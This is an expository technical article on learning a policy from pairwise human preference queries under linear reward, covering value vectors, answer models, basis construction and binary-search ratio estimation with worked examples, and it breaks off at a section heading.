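# Learning a policy from pairwise preference queries when reward is linear and the candidate policies are finite

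## The problem: policies as points and preferences as directions

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave from a person's comparisons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for every step the program takes, and the program searches for behaviour that maximises the total. Choosing these numbers is often the hard part. Someone planning a drive may not know whether scenery deserves three points or thirty, but know at once which of two routes they prefer. The program must infer a reward that would explain such answers, then find behaviour that does well by that reward.

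If the reward could be any function, a few comparisons barely constrain it. The problem is much smaller when the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner can already measure and the learner only has to choose from a finite list of policies. The learner then needs to estimate only a handful of weights, just accurately enough to tell which policy on the list is best.

### From trajectories to value vectors

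The usual model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state from the current state and action alone. An episode starts in some initial state and lasts $H$ steps. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$.

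Suppose every step has $k$ measurable features, which form a vector $\phi(s,a)$. A trajectory's feature total is the sum of these vectors over its steps, $\phi(\tau) = \sum_h \phi(s_h, a_h)$. Reward is linear if each step earns $\langle w^*, \phi(s,a)\rangle$, the inner product of its features with a fixed weight vector $w^*$ that the learner doesn't know. The trajectory's return, or total reward, is then $\langle w^*, \phi(\tau)\rangle$.

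A policy usually produces different trajectories on different runs, so its value to the person is an expected return. The weights are constants, and constants come out of an expectation:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\langle w^*, \phi(\tau)\rangle\big] = \big\langle w^*, \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\phi(\tau)]\big\rangle = \langle w^*, \phi(\pi)\rangle .$$

The vector $\phi(\pi)$ of expected feature totals is the policy's value vector. Even if the environment has millions of states, ranking the policies requires only $k$ numbers for each policy and $k$ weights for the person's preferences.

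Versions of this setting differ in their details but keep the inner product. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) assumes fixed-length episodes and nonnegative weights. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses infinite episodes and discounts later features. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) allows different weights at each step and stacks them into one vector. Current robotics work such as *CRED* (2026) also learns a linear reward over trajectory features from pairwise queries.

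How restrictive linearity is depends on the features. As Zhan and colleagues note, one indicator feature for each state-action pair makes linearity cover the tabular case, in which every pair can have its own reward. This requires as many weights as there are pairs. Linearity is therefore a real restriction only when $k$ is small, which is also the only time it saves many questions. The value vectors may also span fewer than $k$ dimensions, for instance because two features always rise and fall together. If they span $d$ dimensions, the value vectors of $d$ well-chosen policies (basis policies) are enough to express those of all the others.

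A small example has four policies and two features. The first feature could be time saved on a journey and the second the quality of the scenery. The person's true weights are $w^* = (3,2)$.

| Policy | Value vector | Value to the person | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 2) | 28 | $w_1/w_2 > 2$ |
| B | (2, 8) | 22 | $w_1/w_2 < 1/2$ |
| C | (6, 6) | 30 | $1/2 < w_1/w_2 < 2$ |
| D | (5, 5) | 25 | never |

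The last column assumes positive weights and follows from comparing the policies in pairs. A beats C when $8w_1 + 2w_2 > 6w_1 + 6w_2$, which simplifies to $w_1 > 2w_2$. B beats C when $2w_1 + 8w_2 > 6w_1 + 6w_2$, or $w_2 > 2w_1$. D always loses to C because C has one more unit of each feature. The person's own ratio is 1.5, which is inside C's range.

### How the person answers

In a preference query, a person sees two options and says which is better. The options can be trajectories, sets of trajectories or whole policies. The difference between their feature vectors is the query direction $x$, and the answer depends on the weights only through $\langle w^*, x\rangle$, the difference in value. Comparing A and B gives the direction $(6,-6)$, so the answer depends on whether the first feature matters more than the second, not on how much the two matter together.

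Shao and colleagues assume that the person answers without random error but cannot distinguish policies whose values are close. The person prefers $\pi_1$ if $\langle w^*, \phi(\pi_1) - \phi(\pi_2)\rangle$ exceeds an indifference threshold $\eta$, prefers $\pi_2$ if the difference is below $-\eta$, and otherwise answers "indistinguishable". (They write $\epsilon$ for this threshold, but here $\varepsilon$ stands for the accuracy wanted of the final policy.) The values of C and A differ by 2, so a person with $\eta = 1$ picks C over A, while a person with $\eta = 3$ cannot distinguish them but still picks A over B, where the difference is 6. Repeating a question gives no new information because the answer never changes.

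Most of the other work assumes noisy answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two trajectories,

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\langle w^*, \phi(\tau_1) - \phi(\tau_2)\rangle\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps a difference of zero to a probability of 1/2 and a large positive difference to a probability near 1. If each policy in the example always produces the same trajectory, the person picks C over A about 88% of the time and C over B about 99.97% of the time. Repeating a question now helps, because the share of answers on each side is informative.

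The two models are closer than they look, because allowing ties in Bradley–Terry produces a gradual version of the threshold. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe Davidson's 1970 extension of Bradley–Terry, which allows ties. For a value difference $\delta$, the probability of a tie is $\nu/(e^{\delta/2} + e^{-\delta/2} + \nu)$, where $\nu$ sets how readily the person declares one. With $\nu = 1$, a tie has probability 1/3 when the options are equally good, about 0.24 at a difference of 2, and under 0.02 at a difference of 8.

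Both models are idealised in much the same way, because they let only the value difference influence the answer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) points out that the usual Bradley–Terry model does not account for attention, and adjusts the model for each query according to the features the person will probably attend to. Drago and colleagues object instead that a person torn between speed and safety may rationally refuse to choose, and that this answer is distinct from indifference. A single set of weights cannot represent that refusal, or a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

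### What the answers can reveal

Each value vector can be drawn as a point and the weights as an arrow from the origin. A policy's value is how far its point lies along the arrow, multiplied by the arrow's length. An exact answer to one query cuts the space of possible arrows in two. If the person prefers C to A, the query direction is $(-2,4)$ and the learner can discard all weights with $-2w_1 + 4w_2 \le 0$, leaving $w_1/w_2 < 2$. If the person also prefers C to B, the direction is $(4,-2)$ and $w_1/w_2$ must exceed 1/2.

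After those two answers the learner can return C with certainty. But $w^*$ is still known only roughly, since a person who cares nearly twice as much about time as about scenery and another with the opposite leaning would both have given the same answers. Finding the best policy on a list can take far fewer queries than finding the weights. With a threshold, the learner may return a slightly worse policy. The person with $\eta = 3$ calls A and C indistinguishable, so a learner might settle for A. That loses them 2 units of value, which is within the threshold.

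Comparisons cannot reveal some facts about the reward, however many questions the learner asks. Adding 100 to the return of every trajectory leaves the differences between returns unchanged, so the answers stay the same. With linear reward, a feature has this effect if its total is the same in every trajectory, as a step count is when all episodes are equally long. The learner cannot infer that feature's weight from comparisons, but does not need it to find the best candidate, because any part of $w^*$ perpendicular to all the differences between candidates adds the same amount to every candidate's value.

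The learner may choose the wrong policy when the candidates differ in a direction that no query tested. A learner that asked only about A and B in the example would find that $w_1 > w_2$ but could not rule out A as the best policy. The usual condition for recovering a linear reward under the Bradley–Terry model, given by Drago and colleagues, is that the feature differences in the queries span the whole feature space.

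The length of the arrow does not affect which policy is best. With exact answers and no threshold, it does not affect the answers either, so people with weights $(3,2)$ and $(300,200)$ behave identically. With a threshold $\eta$, the length relative to $\eta$ determines how many pairs a person can tell apart, so multiplying both the weights and $\eta$ by 100 changes nothing. Shao and colleagues leave the weights unnormalised because their length matters in this case.

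Noisy answers reveal the length of $w$ as well as its direction. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves this for unlimited data. Exact comparisons of trajectories yield only an order, but under Bradley–Terry noise the frequency of each answer measures how far apart the options are. In the example, the log-odds of choosing C over A are $-2w_1 + 4w_2$, and an 88% share corresponds to log-odds of 2. The log-odds of choosing C over B are $4w_1 - 2w_2$, and the 99.97% share corresponds to log-odds of 8. Solving these two equations gives $w = (3,2)$. Weights of $(0.3, 0.2)$, which point in the same direction, would have made the first share about 55%.

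This depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, as Skalse and colleagues stress, and most other kinds of noise would not give the same information. It also requires many answers. The person in the example chooses B over C about once in 3,000 questions, so a learner would need a long time to estimate that frequency well. Sample-size bounds include a constant $\kappa$ for this difficulty, and it grows as answers approach certainty. The length of $w^*$ is recoverable in principle but seldom worth recovering, because the choice of policy does not depend on it.

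Exact comparisons between trajectories are not enough to determine preferences between policies in one situation, when the environment is random. Suppose three trajectories have feature totals $(10,0)$, $(0,10)$ and $(0,0)$. A person with weights $(3,2)$ values them at 30, 20 and 0, and a person with weights $(3,1)$ values them at 30, 10 and 0, so both rank them the same way. Suppose each person can then choose between the second trajectory for sure and a policy that yields the first or the third with equal chance. The gamble is worth 15 to both, so the first person should decline it and the second should accept. Their rankings of the three trajectories cannot reveal this difference. Skalse and colleagues show that exact comparisons between lotteries over trajectories can, since these fix the returns up to a shift and a positive rescaling. A policy in a random environment is such a lottery,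 so exact comparisons between policies carry information that exact comparisons between trajectories lack.

### Why a finite set of policies is enough

An MDP normally has infinitely many policies, because a policy can randomise. When reward is linear, however, the choice can be restricted to a finite list without losing anything of value.

Toss a coin at the start of an episode, follow A on heads and B on tails. The value vector of this mixture is the midpoint of A and B, which is $(5,5)$, the same point as D. Mixtures in other proportions fill in the line between A and B, and mixtures of more policies fill in the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing all the points. Now let $p_i$ be the share of policy $\pi_i$ in a mixture. For any weights $w$,

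$$\Big\langle w, \sum_i p_i\,\phi(\pi_i)\Big\rangle = \sum_i p_i\,\langle w, \phi(\pi_i)\rangle \le \max_i \langle w, \phi(\pi_i)\rangle ,$$

because an average cannot exceed its largest member. Some corner of the hull is therefore at least as good as every other point in it, whatever the person's weights. In the example the hull is the triangle with corners A, B and C. D lies on an edge, and a learner could strike it off the list before asking anything.

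Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*, show that the region has finitely many corners when episodes have a fixed length. They describe a policy by its state-action frequencies, the probability at each time of being in a given state and taking a given action. The frequencies cannot be negative, they must match the initial distribution at the first step, and at each later step the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of moving into it from the step before. These conditions are linear, so the possible frequencies form a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. The corners correspond to deterministic policies, which never randomise. Expected feature totals are linear in the frequencies, so they also form a polytope, and each of its corners comes from a corner of the frequency polytope.

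The result also holds beyond fixed-length episodes. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove it for discounted rewards when an episode can start in any state, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) establishes the same geometry for long-run averages. All three results require finitely many states and actions.

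A finite set of policies can still be very large. Ten states with four actions each allow $4^{10}$ deterministic policies that don't depend on time, a little over a million. So in practice, either a designer supplies a shorter candidate set $\Pi$, or the learner computes the best policy for given weights when it needs one, without listing them all. In the first case, the learner is guaranteed only to find the best policy in $\Pi$. Shao and colleagues take the second approach, using standard planning methods, which are fast when the MDP is known.

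The corner argument depends on linearity. If we add a fifth policy at $(6.8, 4)$, no other policy beats it on both features, because A has worse scenery and C saves less time. But the new policy lies just inside the triangle, so no weights make it the best choice. A person who wanted this compromise for reasons that no weighted sum can express would never receive it.

### What counts as success, and what it costs

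One natural goal is to finish with a good policy. A returned policy $\hat\pi$ is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's:

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\langle w^*, \phi(\pi)\rangle - \langle w^*, \phi(\hat\pi)\rangle \le \varepsilon .$$

In the example A is 2-optimal and B only 8-optimal. With noisy answers the learner can promise this only with high probability.

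The alternative is to behave well during learning. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues define regret over $T$ rounds, in each of which the learner runs two policies $\pi_t$ and $\pi'_t$, as the total shortfall from the best value $V^*$, averaged over the pair:

$$R(T) = \tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(2V^* - V(\pi_t) - V(\pi'_t)\big).$$

Keeping regret low during learning can conflict with finding a good final policy. Each comparison of A with B adds $(2+8)/2 = 5$ units of regret, however useful the answer, while comparing C with itself adds no regret but provides no information. Regret is the right measure when people are affected by the policies being tried, as users of a live recommendation service are. In a simulator, only the returned policy matters, so the learner can show the person bad behaviour as long as the comparison is informative. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that a bound on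 cumulative regret does not by itself bound the shortfall of the last policy tried, and they analyse separate variants of their algorithm for the two goals.

Learning can require both answers from a person and runs in the environment. Query complexity counts only the answers. Runs are often far easier to obtain, and a method can use fewer of one while using more of the other. Shao and colleagues start from a known MDP, so they need only computation and answers. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2020) has an unknown environment and bounds comparisons and environment steps separately. Its bound on steps is $H$ times its bound on comparisons, plus a term for exploration that involves no person. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) studies a different trade-off, between regret and the number of queries, by setting a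 threshold in the algorithm based on the number of rounds.

The 2020 paper does not assume that reward is linear, and the number of comparisons its method needs grows with the square of the number of states. For linear reward, the method of Zhan and colleagues needs a number that depends on the reward's features, the horizon and the noise, but not on the complexity of the transitions. This number is far smaller in a large environment with a few meaningful features, which is the main practical reason to assume linear reward.

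A counting argument gives a minimum number of queries that any method needs with exact answers. Each query has at most three possible answers, so $Q$ queries can produce at most $3^Q$ different records, and a learner cannot distinguish more cases than that. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses this argument to show that learning linear utilities to accuracy $\varepsilon$ for every possible option takes on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries in the worst case. Choosing from a finite list is a weaker requirement, and the same argument requires only $3^Q \ge |\Pi|$ when each candidate is the sole acceptable choice for some person. For a thousand policies, that means at least seven queries.

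## Building a small set of policies that spans the candidates

Even with a thousand candidates, the learner only has to ask the person about $d$ basis policies whose value vectors span those of all the candidates. If a policy's value vector is a linear combination of others, $\phi(\pi) = \sum_i c_i\,\phi(\pi_i)$, then its value to the person is the same combination of their values, $\sum_i c_i V(\pi_i)$. The learner can compute the coefficients $c_i$ from the features alone, so once it knows the values of the basis policies, it can calculate the value of every other candidate. Choosing the best candidate requires only relative values, so the learner can use one basis policy as a benchmark and estimate the values of the others as multiples of its value.

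In Algorithm 1 of Shao and colleagues, the learner builds such a basis by first finding a benchmark policy that the person values reasonably highly, then adding policies whose value vectors point in new directions.

### Choosing the benchmark

A benchmark that is worth nothing to the person is useless, because no nonzero value is a multiple of zero. If the benchmark is worth only a little, small errors in the person's answers become large errors in the multiples. The learner doesn't know the weights yet, so it starts with policies that are extreme in one feature.

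For each feature $j$, let $\pi^{(j)}$ be the policy with the highest expected total of that feature. The learner finds it by planning as if feature $j$ were the whole reward. Line 1 of the algorithm makes $\pi^{(1)}$ the provisional winner. In lines 2 to 5, the person compares the provisional winner with $\pi^{(2)}, \dots, \pi^{(k)}$ in turn. A challenger replaces the provisional winner only if the person prefers it, not if the person answers "indistinguishable". After $k-1$ comparisons, line 6 makes the final winner the benchmark $\pi_1$ and records the direction of its value vector as $u_1$.

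In the example with weights $(3,2)$, A saves the most time and B has the best scenery. A is worth 28 and B is worth 22, so a person with an indifference threshold below 6 prefers A, and A becomes the benchmark.

Let $v^*$ be the value of the best policy. Shao and colleagues prove that the benchmark is worth at least $v^*/(2k)$ if no weight or feature is negative and $\eta \le v^*/(2k)$. Their proof starts by showing that the threshold costs at most $\eta$ in total, however many comparisons the person makes. The provisional winner's value never falls, because a challenger replaces it only by being better by more than $\eta$. A rejected challenger was at most $\eta$ better than the provisional winner at that point, so it is at most $\eta$ better than the final one. Therefore

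$$V(\pi_1) \ge \max_j V(\pi^{(j)}) - \eta .$$

It remains to show that at least one single-feature optimum is worth $v^*/k$. Writing $\pi^*$ for the best policy and $\phi_j$ for the total of feature $j$,

$$v^* = \sum_{j=1}^k w^*_j\,\phi_j(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^k w^*_j\,\phi_j(\pi^{(j)}) \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^k V(\pi^{(j)}) .$$

The first inequality holds because no policy has more of feature $j$ than $\pi^{(j)}$. The second holds because the other features of $\pi^{(j)}$ cannot contribute a negative amount to its value. The $k$ values on the right sum to at least $v^*$, so the largest is at least $v^*/k$. Subtracting $\eta$ leaves at least $v^*/(2k)$.

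In the example, the three expressions equal 30, 40 and 50, and the guarantee is 7.5, far below A's actual value of 28. The guarantee isn't always this loose. Suppose there are ten features and ten specialist policies, each with one unit of its own feature and none of the others, plus a generalist with 0.99 units of every feature. If a person gives every feature a weight of 1, the generalist is worth 9.9 to them and each specialist is worth 1. The benchmark is worth about a tenth of the best policy here, so some dependence on $k$ is unavoidable when the benchmark has to be a single-feature optimum.

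The assumption about signs matters too. For example, a person with weights $(1,-1)$ might compare policies at $(10,10)$ and $(5,0)$. The first policy becomes the benchmark because it has the most of both features, but it is worth 0 to this person, while the second is worth 5. If everyone dislikes a feature, the designer can reverse it and count minutes saved instead of minutes lost. Reversal alone doesn't work for a feature that some people like and others dislike, such as motorway driving.

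### Adding the missing directions

The learner now needs policies whose value vectors are not multiples of the benchmark's. In line 8, it picks an orthonormal basis for the subspace orthogonal to the value vectors chosen so far, that is, a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace. With $i-1$ policies chosen, the basis has $k+1-i$ vectors, and any orthonormal basis of the subspace works.

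For each axis $\rho$, the learner then finds the policies with the largest component $\langle \rho, \phi(\pi)\rangle$ along $\rho$ and along the opposite direction, $-\rho$. Each search is an ordinary planning problem, with $\langle \rho, \phi(s,a)\rangle$ or its negative as the reward for each step. The axis may have negative entries even though the person's weights have none, because this reward only serves to find policies that lie far out in a given direction. In lines 9 to 12, the learner picks the policy with the largest component along any axis, adds it to the basis, and records the axis as $u_i$. It then repeats the search in the rest of the space. The learner stops when the largest component is zero, because every candidate then lies in the span of the basis.

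The learner doesn't need to know $d$ in advance, because $d$ is the number of policies in the basis at the end. Finding $d$ is easy only because the features are given. Drago and colleagues note that when a person can call options incomparable, finding the smallest number of objectives that can explain a finite set of such judgements is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

With A as the benchmark in the example, only one axis is orthogonal to $(8,2)$, namely $(-2,8)/\sqrt{68}$. The components along it are as follows.

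| Policy | Value vector | Component along $(-2,8)/\sqrt{68}$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 2) | 0 |
| B | (2, 8) | 7.28 |
| C | (6, 6) | 4.37 |
| D | (5, 5) | 3.64 |

B has the largest component and joins the basis. A and B span the plane, so the search is over.

C is the best policy for this person even though it isn't in the basis, which the learner uses to measure the weights and not as a shortlist. C's value vector is $0.6\,\phi(A) + 0.6\,\phi(B)$, so the learner can calculate its value as $0.6 \times 28 + 0.6 \times 22 = 30$ without ever showing C to the person. C can be worth more than both A and B because its coefficients sum to 1.2, while those of a random mixture sum to 1 and can't give a value above A's 28.

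Shao and colleagues point out that their method applies to any set of points whose value is an unknown linear function of their coordinates, not just points from an MDP. Their example is coffee beans that suppliers describe by body, aroma and roast. With an explicit list of candidates, each planning problem can be solved by computing one inner product per candidate and keeping the candidate with the largest.

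### Why the single-feature optima are not enough

The $k$ policies from the benchmark stage do not always form a basis, so they cannot replace the search. If one policy has the highest value of two features, fewer than $k$ of them are distinct. Shao and colleagues give an example where the policies do not form a basis even though all $k$ are distinct. It has one state, one step and four actions, so each action is a policy.

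| Action | Value vector | Has the most of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 4, 2) | feature 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2, 3) | feature 3 |
| 3 | (85/12, 25/6, 35/12) ≈ (7.08, 4.17, 2.92) | feature 2 |
| 4 | (1, 3, 2) | none |

The third vector equals 5/6 of the first plus 5/12 of the second, so the three optima span only a plane, and action 4 lies outside it. A learner that used these optima as its basis could never measure the weights in the remaining direction.

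The gap would do no harm here to a person with nonnegative weights, since action 4 is no better than action 1 on any feature. But it would matter if action 4 had the value vector $(7.5, 4.1, 2.95)$, which still doesn't have the highest value on any feature. People with weights $(1,1,1)$ and $(1/3, 17/6, 0)$ agree exactly about the first three actions, which are worth 14, 6 and about 14.17 to both. Action 4 is worth 14.55 to the first person, who prefers it to the other three, but about 14.12 to the second, who prefers action 3. No comparison among the single-feature optima, or among mixtures of them, could separate these two people. Algorithm 1 would find action 4 when it searched the direction orthogonal to the plane.

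### Why the component should be large

If the basis values were exact, the learner could add any policy with a nonzero component in a new direction, because the basis would stay linearly independent. But the person cannot distinguish policies of similar value, so the learner has only approximate basis values, and a small component magnifies the error.

If we add a fifth candidate, E, at $(7.9, 2)$, its component along $(-2,8)/\sqrt{68}$ is only about 0.02, but A and E are linearly independent and so form a valid basis. A is worth 28 and E 27.7. A person with $\eta = 1$ calls them indistinguishable, and the learner may conclude that they are equally good. Since they differ only by 0.1 units of time saved, the learner would then infer that time has no weight and return B, which has the best scenery but is the worst policy on the list for this person.

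The same imprecision matters little when A and B are the basis. If the learner knows only that B is worth between 21 and 23 when A is worth 28, its estimate for C is between 29.4 and 30.6, still above A. Shao and colleagues describe the general failure, in which every other basis policy differs from the benchmark in one extra feature, by just enough to be worth $\eta$ more. The person cannot distinguish any of them from the benchmark, so the estimated weights can be $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ even if the true weights are very different.

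Picking the policy with the largest component in a remaining direction helps even when that component is small. Another of their examples has basis policies at $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,t)$, where $t$ is tiny. If the learner misjudges the third policy's value by $e$, its estimate of the third weight is off by $e/t$, which may be very large. But the learner chose this policy because no other has more than $t$ of the third feature, so the mistaken weight changes any policy's value by at most $t \times e/t = e$. The learner can still estimate the values accurately, and it needs only the values to choose a policy. Shao and colleagues therefore bound the error in the values directly, since a bound on the distance between the estimated and true weights would be useless here.

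The protection is weaker when several directions remain, because the learner searches only along the axes it picked. With two axes left, it chooses a policy with components $(6,0)$ over one with components $(5,5)$, although the second policy's overall component is longer, at 7.07. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy's component in any unspanned direction is more than $\sqrt{k}$ times the chosen one. The learner searches along axes because the planner can maximise a weighted sum of features but not the length of a vector. With an explicit list of policies, the learner could compute the lengths and pick the policy with the longest component.

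These factors can compound. To match a candidate in the last direction added, the learner may need up to $\sqrt{k}$ copies of the last basis policy. Those copies also have components in earlier directions, which the learner has to offset with copies of earlier policies, and so on back towards the benchmark. In the proof by Shao and colleagues, once the components have become small, the error bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt{k}+1$ for each direction added. With nine features the factor is 4, so six such directions multiply the bound by 4,096. This is a worst case, and the errors in a real problem may be much smaller.

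### A basis with bounded coefficients

Using a barycentric spanner as the basis avoids the compounding. *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (2023), following Awerbuch and Kleinberg, defines a barycentric spanner of a set as a basis drawn from the set such that every member is a linear combination of basis vectors with coefficients between $-1$ and $1$. A $\lambda$-approximate spanner allows coefficients between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. If the learner knows the ratio of each basis policy's value to the benchmark's to within $e$, then its error in this ratio for any candidate is at most $\lambda(d-1)e$. The factor is $d-1$ because the benchmark is one of the $d$ basis policies and its ratio is 1 by definition.

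Such a basis always exists for a finite set. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) gives the standard construction, which reduces the space to $d$ dimensions if necessary and then chooses the $d$ vectors whose determinant is largest in absolute value. Replacing a basis vector with a candidate multiplies the determinant by the candidate's coefficient on that vector. Since no replacement can increase the largest determinant, no coefficient can exceed 1 in absolute value. In the four-policy example, the determinant of A and B is 60 in absolute value, that of A and C or of B and C is 36, and the other pairs give 30 or less. A and B are therefore a spanner, and C's coefficients are $36/60 = 0.6$, as before.

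Checking every set of $d$ policies would be slow, but for any $\lambda > 1$ a learner can find a $\lambda$-approximate spanner with on the order of $d^2\log_\lambda d$ calls to a procedure that maximises a linear function over the set. In an MDP, each call solves one planning problem. *Efficient Kernelized Learning in Polyhedral Games Beyond Full-Information* (2025) uses this spanner construction to keep the variance of its loss estimates low, for much the same reason that large components help a preference learner. *Learning in Observable POMDPs* also notes that at most $d$ calls are enough to find a spanning set that is linearly independent, so the extra calls are needed only to bound the coefficients.

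Planning is often only approximate, for instance when the learner has estimated the transition probabilities from data. *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (2023) handles this case with an algorithm called RobustSpanner. For vectors of length at most 1 and a tolerance $\varepsilon_0$, it stops after

$$d + \Big\lceil \tfrac{d}{2}\log_\lambda \tfrac{100\,d}{\varepsilon_0^2} \Big\rceil$$

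iterations, with at most twice that many calls each to the planner and to a routine that estimates value vectors. With $d = 5$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, that is 45 iterations. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) restates the same guarantee and relies on it for a different class of environments.

A spanner would also supply a benchmark, though Shao and colleagues don't use one. If no weight or feature is negative, the best policy's value is at most $\lambda$ times the sum of the basis policies' values, so at least one basis policy has value at least $v^*/(\lambda d)$. The person could find such a policy, to within $\eta$, in $d-1$ comparisons. This is the same kind of guarantee as the one for single-feature optima, with $d$ in place of $k$.

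### Planning cost and reuse across users

Algorithm 1 queries the person only to choose the benchmark, which takes $k-1$ comparisons. The rest is computation on a known environment. The learner first solves $k$ planning problems to find the single-feature optima. It then searches for new directions, solving two problems per axis. The first search has $k-1$ axes, the next has $k-2$, and so on, which adds at most $k(k-1)$ problems, for a total of at most $k^2$. With five features, the person answers four questions and the computer solves up to 25 planning problems. Each problem takes on the order of $H|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|$ steps for $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions.

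Much of this work can be reused across users. The single-feature optima are the same for everyone, and once the learner fixes a benchmark, the search for the other basis policies doesn't depend on the user's weights. Since there are only $k$ possible benchmarks, the learner can build and store one basis for each. A new user then answers the $k-1$ benchmark questions, and the learner looks up the matching basis before estimating that user's weights.

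Shao and colleagues put the number of planning problems for $n$ users on the order of $k^3 + n$, where the $n$ term is for planning once with each user's estimated weights. With five features and a thousand users, an exact count gives at most 105 problems for all the stored bases and 1,000 for the users' final policies, while starting afresh for each user could take 26,000. The users must share an environment, including its starting state, so commuters who set out from different suburbs would need different bases.

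## Estimating the weights and selecting the best policy

Once the learner has a basis, it must estimate the ratio of each basis policy's value to the benchmark's. A direct comparison doesn't reveal this ratio. In the example, the person prefers A to B, and would do so whether B were worth almost as much as A or nothing at all. Shao and colleagues measure the ratio by making the better policy worse in known proportions until the person can no longer say which of the two is better.

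### Measuring a ratio with comparisons

To make a policy worse by a known amount, the learner mixes it with a "do nothing" policy $\pi_0$. This policy earns zero on every feature, so it is worth zero whatever the person's weights. For a commuter it means not travelling, and for a chess player refusing the game. If the learner runs the benchmark $\pi_1$ with probability $p$ and does nothing otherwise, the mixture is worth

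$$p\,V(\pi_1) + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p\,V(\pi_1).$$

In the example, A is worth 28, so a coin toss between A and staying at home is worth 14. If the person can't say whether they prefer B or a mixture that runs A with probability $p$ and otherwise stays at home, then B is worth about $p$ times as much as A.

Let $\alpha_i = V(\pi_i)/V(\pi_1)$ for each basis policy $\pi_i$. Algorithm 3 of Shao and colleagues estimates this ratio by binary search over trial values $a$. If $a \le 1$, the person compares $\pi_i$ with a mixture that runs the benchmark $\pi_1$ with probability $a$. If $a > 1$, it cannot be a probability, so the person instead compares $\pi_1$ with a mixture that runs $\pi_i$ with probability $1/a$. In both cases, the true ratio is above $a$ if the person prefers the side with $\pi_i$, and below $a$ if they prefer the side with $\pi_1$. If the person answers "indistinguishable", the search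 stops and $a$ becomes the estimate $\hat\alpha_i$.

The benchmark has value at least $v^*/(2k)$, so no ratio can exceed $2k$. The search starts at $2k$, which is 4 in the example, and takes eight queries with $\eta = 0.5$.

| Trial ratio | Value of the side with A | Value of the side with B | Answer | Range left for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 5.5 | A | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 28 | 11 | A | 0 to 2 |
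| 1 | 28 | 22 | A | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 22 | B | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 21 | 22 | B | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | 24.5 | 22 | A | 0.75 to 0.875 |
| 0.8125 | 22.75 | 22 | A | 0.75 to 0.8125 |
| 0.78125 | 21.875 | 22 | indistinguishable | search stops |

The true ratio is 22/28, or about 0.7857, so the estimate is off by less than 0.005. The first three queries were unnecessary here, because the person had already preferred A to B when the learner chose the benchmark. A learner that reused this answer could start at 0.5.

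Suppose instead that the second basis policy were C, which is worth 30. The search would again try 4, 2 and 1, but at 1 the person would prefer C. It would then try 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and 1.0625. At 1.0625, the person compares A with a mixture that runs C about 94% of the time and is worth 28.24. They can't tell this from A's 28, so the search stops there, close to the true ratio of 1.0714.

The size of the error depends on which side the learner dilutes. When $a \le 1$, "indistinguishable" means that $a V(\pi_1)$ and $V(\pi_i)$ differ by at most $\eta$, so the ratio is off by at most $\eta/V(\pi_1)$. When $a > 1$, $V(\pi_1)$ and $V(\pi_i)/a$ differ by at most $\eta$. Multiplying by $a$ to recover the ratio also multiplies the error, and $a$ can be as large as $2k$. Since $V(\pi_1) \ge v^*/(2k)$ whenever $\eta \le v^*/(2k)$, both cases satisfy

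$$|\hat\alpha_i - \alpha_i| \;\le\; \frac{2k\,\eta}{V(\pi_1)} \;\le\; \frac{4k^2\eta}{v^*}.$$

For the example this gives 0.27, which is very loose. The limit for a ratio below 1 is $0.5/28$, or about 0.018.

Each answer halves the range, which starts at a width of $4k$. The search must stop by the time the trial ratio is within $\eta/V(\pi_1)$ of the truth, so each ratio takes at most $\lceil\log_2(4kV(\pi_1)/\eta)\rceil$ queries, or nine in the example. With five features, five basis policies and a person who notices differences of 1% of the benchmark's value, each of the four ratios takes at most eleven queries and choosing the benchmark takes another four, for a total of at most 48. A person ten times as discerning would answer three or four more questions per ratio. The number of candidates doesn't affect the count. The method avoids a lower bound for learners that can only compare members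 of a fixed set, because most of the mixtures in its queries aren't candidates.

### From ratios to a choice

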